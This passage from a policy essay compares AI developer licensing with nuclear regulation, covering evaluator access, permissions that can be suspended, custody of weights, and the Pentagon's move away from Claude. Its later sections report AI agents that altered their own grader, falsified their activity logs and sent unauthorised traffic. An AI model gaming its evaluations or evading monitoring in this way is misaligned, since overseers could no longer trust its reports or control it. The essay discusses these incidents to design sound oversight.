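| Who controls redaction | The NRC, under federal law | Anthropic, within agreed categories | OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
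| Who can order a stop | The NRC | Nobody at METR | Nobody at Transluce |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it may redact certain categories of material and decides what falls into them. In the November assessment, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the material could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected.

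By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), although it could have vetoed the entire review. The reviewers had very little access and worked only from the company's own internal report. Evaluators with better access see more secrets, which gives the company more to remove, so readers may get a better-informed conclusion but less of the evidence for it. A nuclear plant's owner can ask the NRC to withhold trade secrets, but the NRC decides whether to agree.

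Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Outsiders know least about these models, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose that. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

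*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, mainly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. It also cites METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. The point about authority is correct, and it also undermines Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners, whose agencies can order a bank to stop unsafe practices. But evaluators without such powers can still be useful. GAO and the NRC's inspector general could not close a reactor, yet their reports are a large part of why we know how the NRC handled Millstone and Davis-Besse.

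A closer nuclear parallel is INPO, the industry's own evaluator. Its letter to the directors of Peach Bottom's owner helped remove the people running the company. Transluce's full report to the board committee could work similarly. That committee can halt a release under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025, but it belongs to OpenAI's own foundation, so it is not an outside authority. INPO also wrote its letter while the NRC was keeping the reactors shut. If METR or Transluce found a serious danger in a model still in training, it could warn the company, but these arrangements would not allow either evaluator or any of the three states to order the training to stop.

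## Writing an AI developer's licence that can be suspended or withdrawn

A regulator that revokes a nuclear licence may lose control of a hazard that remains on the site. A government that licensed frontier AI developers could avoid this problem because it would be writing the licence from scratch. Researchers have published proposals for parts of such a licence. The nuclear cases suggest other parts, but nobody appears to have tested these inferences on an AI developer.

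### Dividing the permission

In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues separate a licence to develop a frontier model from a licence to release it widely. A release licence alone would come too late if somebody stole or leaked the model first. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) would let an outside supervisor stop developers from starting a training run above a set amount of computing, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a sealed test environment.

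Holding a model's weights should also require a separate permission, which stays in force when the regulator suspends the others. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC suspended the owner's authority to run the plant but left the company responsible for the damaged fuel. A model's weights are the closest AI equivalent of that fuel.

| Permission | What suspending it stops | What continues |
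|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Work on new, more capable models | Existing models and their customers |
| Internal use | Staff and automated agents working with an unreleased model | Safety tests in isolation |
| Public release | Sales to new customers or to all customers, and publication of the weights | Service to any customers the regulator exempts |
| Custody of weights | Nothing, until another custodian takes over or the developer deletes every copy | Security, record-keeping and inspection |

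The training and release permissions follow Anderljung and colleagues. Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposed rule on agents would cover part of internal use. The separate custody permission is an inference from the nuclear cases, but it also fits what Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, told the US Senate. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), he wanted a licensing regime with guarantees of security before developers deploy their models.

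A regulator could enforce the training permission through the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes processors that would need a digital key from an authority before joining a very large training run. The key would expire, so the authority could revoke permission by not renewing the key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a variant in which each key unlocks a fixed number of operations, after which the chip shuts down or slows down until its operator gets another key.

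Expiring keys have the same advantage as Canada's short reactor licences, but they work only on chips with the mechanism built in. A key that covered every use of a chip would also cut off customers when it expired, so each part of the licence would need its own key.

### Duties that outlast the licence

A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up about two terabytes and fits on a single hard drive. Unlike spent fuel, it does not become less dangerous by itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that thieves could run a stolen model without any of its developer's safeguards, and that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. It identified no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

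A developer that loses its other permissions should therefore still have to:

- guard the weights and account for every copy;
- preserve its training records, test results and logs;
- report incidents, including old ones that it discovers later;
- keep enough staff to do this work and let inspectors in.

This list is an inference from British and Japanese nuclear law, which keep a former licensee responsible for its site.

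Deleting the weights would remove the hazard more completely than anything a nuclear operator can do with its fuel. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) proposes ways for developers to restrict models already in use, including destroying them. But deletion destroys evidence that investigators may need, and a developer can't easily prove that no copy survives elsewhere. Deletion makes more sense at the end of an investigation than at the start.

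Somebody has to pay for all this after the revenue stops. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably have bankrupted several AI start-ups, whose assets are mostly intangible. Anthropic was a possible exception because it could probably raise more money. Developers and their financial commitments have both grown since then. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. A company with commitments that large could run out of cash quickly during a long suspension.

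American reactor owners have to set money aside for decommissioning. An AI developer could likewise have to put enough money in a trust, before it gets its licence, to cover perhaps two years of security, record-keeping and inspection. If that work took 200 people at $500,000 each, it would cost $100 million a year, a large expense for a developer with $500 million in revenue but a small one for the leading companies. The law would have to protect the trust from creditors and, as in Japan, transfer the developer's duties to whoever runs the bankruptcy. The trust would not compensate victims, so developers would also need insurance.

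### Triggers and responses fixed in advance

A licence can attach a consequence to each missed deadline, so that a developer can't keep delaying by submitting new plans, as some nuclear owners did. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a written procedure that sends a concern to a named senior person at the developer, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step.

They also want every developer to publish how long each new model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. The developer would state in advance which tests and incident reviews must be complete before the next training run or release. This would expose "review debt", their term for unresolved findings carried over from one model to the next. They accept that developers will try to game the figures, and that someone still has to judge whether a review is complete.

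*Deployment Corrections* describes many steps short of a shutdown. A developer can block particular users, cap the number of requests, filter outputs, or stop a model from browsing the web or using other software. Some restrictions can start automatically when a problem spreads too fast for people to deliberate. The last option it lists is a ban on redeployment until an independent review approves it.

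The following schedule combines these proposals with lessons from the nuclear cases. The pairing of triggers with responses is an inference, and no author cited here has proposed it in this form.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| First missed security deadline | An explanation under oath within a week, then a binding order with a new date |
| Second missed deadline | No new large training runs until inspectors have confirmed the work |
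| Intruders or AI agents get past the controls on an unreleased model | Internal use of that model stops, apart from isolated tests |
| A released model gives users dangerous help | The developer restricts that ability, or withdraws the model if it can't |
| False statements to the regulator, or a year of suspension without adequate repairs | Proceedings to revoke every permission except custody |

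The first two triggers depend on dates, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that an accident is likely. They will sometimes apply to a developer with a good excuse, so the regulator should be able to waive a response if it publishes its reasons, as the NRC does when it departs from the Action Matrix. A developer that wants a deadline moved should have to supply new evidence about its security. FirstEnergy never supplied such evidence about the reactor lid at Davis-Besse.

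### Customers who depend on the service

Early AI products were easy to withdraw. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days in 2022. *Deployment Corrections* notes that neither was available long enough for many users to depend on it, and predicts that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as customers build on them. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users.

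Such numbers measure how many people a suspension would affect, but not how badly. Most users could probably switch to a rival's chatbot within minutes. Even so, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored it for paying customers within days. A hospital or power company with a model built into its own software would need far longer to switch.

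*Deployment Corrections* recommends listing safety-critical customers, such as emergency services, before anything goes wrong. These customers could keep their access while the developer restricted everyone else's, or they could switch to an older model or human staff. Exemptions are risky, though, because an attacker who broke into an exempt customer's account could keep using the dangerous model.

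The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 already requires the biggest American banks to file resolution plans, or "living wills", explaining how they could go through bankruptcy without severe damage to the financial system. A plan identifies the bank's critical operations, the staff and computer systems they need, and the parts of the bank that could be sold. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) review it. If they jointly find it not credible and the bank doesn't fix it, they can limit the bank's growth and eventually make it sell businesses.

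In April 2016, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation rejected five large US banks' plans for being wound down in bankruptcy. Wells Fargo was healthy, but its revised plan was still inadequate that December, so the regulators barred it from setting up international banking units or acquiring non-bank subsidiaries until it corrected the plan the next year. An AI regulator could similarly refuse a developer permission for its next large training run until it had a workable plan for moving its customers to substitutes if it lost its licence. The plan should name critical customers, test their substitutes and estimate how long each customer would take to switch.

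Bank failures also show how a successor can take over. When Silicon Valley Bank failed on a Friday in March 2023, the FDIC moved its business into a temporary "bridge bank", and depositors had access to their money on Monday. Another bank bought most of the business about two weeks later. A competent company could similarly take over an AI model if it had the weights, the software around them and enough chips. This would be easier than finding a new operator for Monju, but every transfer creates another copy to guard. A successor makes sense only if the developer was the problem, because a dangerous model would be just as dangerous if another company ran it.

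Regulators may prepare a plan and then not use it. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, the Swiss authorities arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead of putting the bank through the resolution they had prepared. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the Swiss regulator had worried about the bank for years without using its strongest power.

### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The best evidence of dependence on a single developer comes from the US Defense Department, which stopped using Anthropic's models in 2026 because of a contract dispute. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous weapons, while the department insisted on "all lawful uses".

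The military relied heavily on Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported in March that until recently Anthropic had supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. Staff used it in the war on Iran, mainly to sift intelligence reports, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

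On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving heavy users such as the Defense Department six months to do so. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set the same six-month limit an hour later. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records both announcements. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows that the deadline then slipped twice.

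| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | The six-month phase-out begins, due to end on 27 August |
| 6 March | A Pentagon memo allows 180 days, until 2 September |
| 26 March | A court blocks the ban but leaves the department free to change suppliers |
| 2 April | A second memo restarts the 180 days, moving the deadline to 29 September |
| 10 September | A senior official says about 90 per cent of classified work has moved |
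| 5 October | The BBC reports that the department has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The move therefore took a little over seven months. In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer had expected to need more than a month just to start, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Scientific American explained that staff had to remove each connection to Claude separately, and that any replacement needed security approval. Some contractors may not have known they used Claude, because it was inside software they had bought from someone else. 정's *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's report, also attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

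The people who managed the change say it went well. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, said that users of its Maven targeting and intelligence system preferred newer versions of ChatGPT. Shyam Sankar of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Neither is neutral, since Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, and Palantir sells Maven. No one independent seems to have measured what the military lost.

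The government also let units apply to keep using Claude in "rare and extraordinary circumstances" where they had no alternative, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). The National Security Agency was using Mythos, a more advanced Anthropic model, when Breaking Defense published *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*. This suggests that the government can replace an older model but may not be able to replace one with abilities no rival can match.

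*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model. In June, the White House told agencies to buy advanced models from several suppliers (*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Having several suppliers is the AI equivalent of spare generating capacity, and it would benefit a licensing regulator as much as it does the military.

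The episode gives some reason to think a planned withdrawal can be managed, but it is weaker evidence about a sudden one. The department had months of notice, Anthropic had offered to help with the move, and rivals wanted the business. A safety suspension might come overnight and affect every customer at once, and rivals might not have enough chips to serve them all. A large organisation seems to need about six months to replace a model in sensitive systems, so a licence should require such customers to have a substitute ready beforehand.

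### Evidence that ends a suspension

A suspended AI model is easier to examine than an idle reactor, because testers can run it in isolation without restoring customers' access. The evidence should come from monitoring systems that the model cannot reach, because a model may tamper with its test results. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an OpenAI incident in mid-2026 in which AI agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs.

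Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent body to define the review before it starts, as medical researchers do with drug trials, so that nobody can change the pass mark to fit the results. They also want proof that somebody has used or tested the developer's power to stop a model. In one scenario in *Deployment Corrections*, the developer tests its repairs before restoring a model and "may" ask outsiders to certify them. Nuclear plants have a long record of broken promises, which suggests that outside checks should be compulsory.

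The evidence for lifting a suspension also has to fit the reason for it. If a developer let intruders reach its weights, good behaviour by the model doesn't show that the weights are now secure, and inspectors should hire people to try to break in. If managers ignored warnings from staff, a new reporting procedure would not be enough. As at Millstone, outside oversight should continue for a while after work resumes. An AI regulator could first restore internal use for a small group, then allow training, and continue extra inspections until the developer had released its next model without repeating the failure.

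### Who decides, how quickly and with what appeal

The Anthropic dispute also shows why it matters who holds such a power. In August the federal district court in California found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon had called the company a security risk partly because it believed Anthropic could disable Claude during military operations, but Anthropic could not reach, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The judge concluded that Anthropic could easily have corrected this mistake if anyone had asked first.

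Under that ruling, the government must normally give a company notice, disclose its unclassified evidence and allow a written reply before labelling it a security risk, unless there is real urgency. But on 25 September, in a separate case under another law, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic by two votes to one and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Both cases concern government purchasing, so neither settles what a licensing regulator would owe a developer.

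The nuclear cases and this dispute together suggest the following rules, all of them inferences:

- The regulator should be separate from any department that buys AI, and should act only on the safety grounds listed in the licence.
- In urgent cases, its order should take effect at once, with written reasons within a day and a hearing within a week.
- In other cases, the developer should get about ten days to reply before the order takes effect.
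- An urgent order should lapse after 30 days unless the regulator renews it with evidence.
- An appeal panel with technical members should decide within a month, and the order should stay in force meanwhile.

The lapse rule matters because a mistaken suspension could do lasting damage. Anthropic says its designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The rule would also put pressure on a slow regulator, which might have to let a dangerous company resume operating because the regulator's experts had not finished their review. A regulator that can't complete an initial review in 30 days probably needs more staff, although some incidents will be hard for anyone to understand that quickly.

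The people who decide whether to suspend or withdraw a licence also need protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying supervisors from a fund that all developers contribute to, so that no developer could dismiss them or stop their pay. After Linda Keen's removal in Canada, it also seems wise to give the regulator's head a fixed term that ministers cannot end without cause. Ministers or legislators could still override a suspension for the sake of customers, but they should have to do so publicly and take responsibility for the risk.

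### A hypothetical suspension, month by month

A hypothetical developer sells one model, A, and is testing a more capable one, B, internally. Its licence gives it until month 1 to limit who can copy B's weights and until month 3 to move the weights to more secure machines. Under an all-or-nothing licence, the regulator can only revoke the whole licence or negotiate.

| Month | What happens | Under an all-or-nothing licence | Under a divided licence |
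|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer misses the first deadline | It sends the regulator an improvement plan | It explains itself under oath and receives a binding order |
| 3 | It misses the second deadline | It sends a new plan, since revocation would cut off every customer over a late upgrade | New large training runs stop, but A stays on sale and staff keep using B |
| 5 | An intruder reaches B's weights, and the developer can't rule out that he copied them | The regulator threatens revocation, then accepts an offer to delay B's release by three months | Internal use of B stops, except for isolated tests |
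| 8 | The developer says the new machines are ready | The agreed delay ends and B goes on sale | Hired testers break in once, so the suspension continues |
| 10 | The developer has fixed the remaining fault | The regulator is still checking the paperwork | The testers fail to get in, and a small group resumes work with B |
| 12 | No further incident has occurred | The regulator closes the file | Training resumes, and extra inspections continue until B's release |

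The comparison slightly understates what a regulator could do under the simpler licence. A determined regulator could negotiate many of the same steps, as the NRC did at plants that were already shut. But this developer is still operating, and both sides know that revoking its licence would harm its customers, so the regulator is in a weak bargaining position.

The divided licence also has serious drawbacks. The developer can't start a large training run for nine months, so it could lose its place among the leaders. It could reasonably complain if the regulator took weeks to inspect finished work. The training ban in month 3 only gives the developer a strong reason to hurry and doesn't prevent the break-in.

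If the security work were still incomplete at month 15, the regulator would start to revoke the training, internal-use and release permissions. The developer would keep guarding both models at the trust's expense, and another company could serve A's customers. But if the intruder did copy B in month 5, the regulator could not recover that copy through either licence.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

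Shutting down a reactor stops its power output, but suspending an AI developer would not necessarily stop its customers from using its models, because a copied model works as well as the original. The Pentagon, for example, could have gone on running Claude on its own systems whatever happened to Anthropic. A suspension order would therefore also have to bind the cloud companies and customers that hold copies. The June presidential memorandum complicates this, because it tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The government would have to be able to shut those systems down itself. If a developer has already published a model's weights, nobody can shut that model down.

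Nuclear oversight is also slow, with quarterly reviews and findings that can take months to rate. In AI, Michael says, the leader changes "every month" and perhaps every week. A review as slow as the NRC's might finish after the developer has already replaced the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A regulator outside the company would probably have taken longer. This is a reason to tie suspensions to dates and events instead of a full diagnosis.

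Regulators also lack a common scale for AI incidents. Nuclear authorities worldwide rate events on a seven-level scale, and the NRC also uses colour ratings. Both are based on decades of operating experience and calculations of how accidents unfold. Without an agreed equivalent for AI, two competent experts could disagree about whether an agent's escape from a test environment was a near-disaster or a nuisance. A regulator could start with facts that are easier to establish, such as whether outsiders gained access to a model's weights, but would then miss some of the most worrying behaviour.

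Rivals gain more when an AI developer pauses than when a reactor does. When a reactor stops, other power stations sell more electricity, but they don't become better at making it. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a developer that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world any safer. That risk makes suspension a much stronger penalty than a fine, but it also gives developers more reason to hide incidents. Applying the same rules to every large developer would reduce the unfairness, though it would not restrain competitors abroad.

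Suspension would probably still be easier for AI than for nuclear power. A data centre has no decay heat or spent fuel to manage, and its owner can rent the chips to someone else. A developer needs only minutes to turn off a model it hosts, or to restore it if the regulator was wrong. Even the Pentagon, an unusually dependent customer, found substitutes in about seven months, whereas a country that closes a large reactor may need years to build a replacement.

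This argument is mostly right about suspension, as long as the developer controls every copy of the model. It may also extend to revocation. A developer that could prove it had deleted its weights would be more like the radiography firms whose licences the NRC revokes after they hand over their radioactive sources than like a nuclear plant. But the argument fails once copies have spread, because revocation would punish the developer and stop its next model while the existing one remained in use. A regulator's powers would therefore be most effective before release, when it could control training and the custody of weights.
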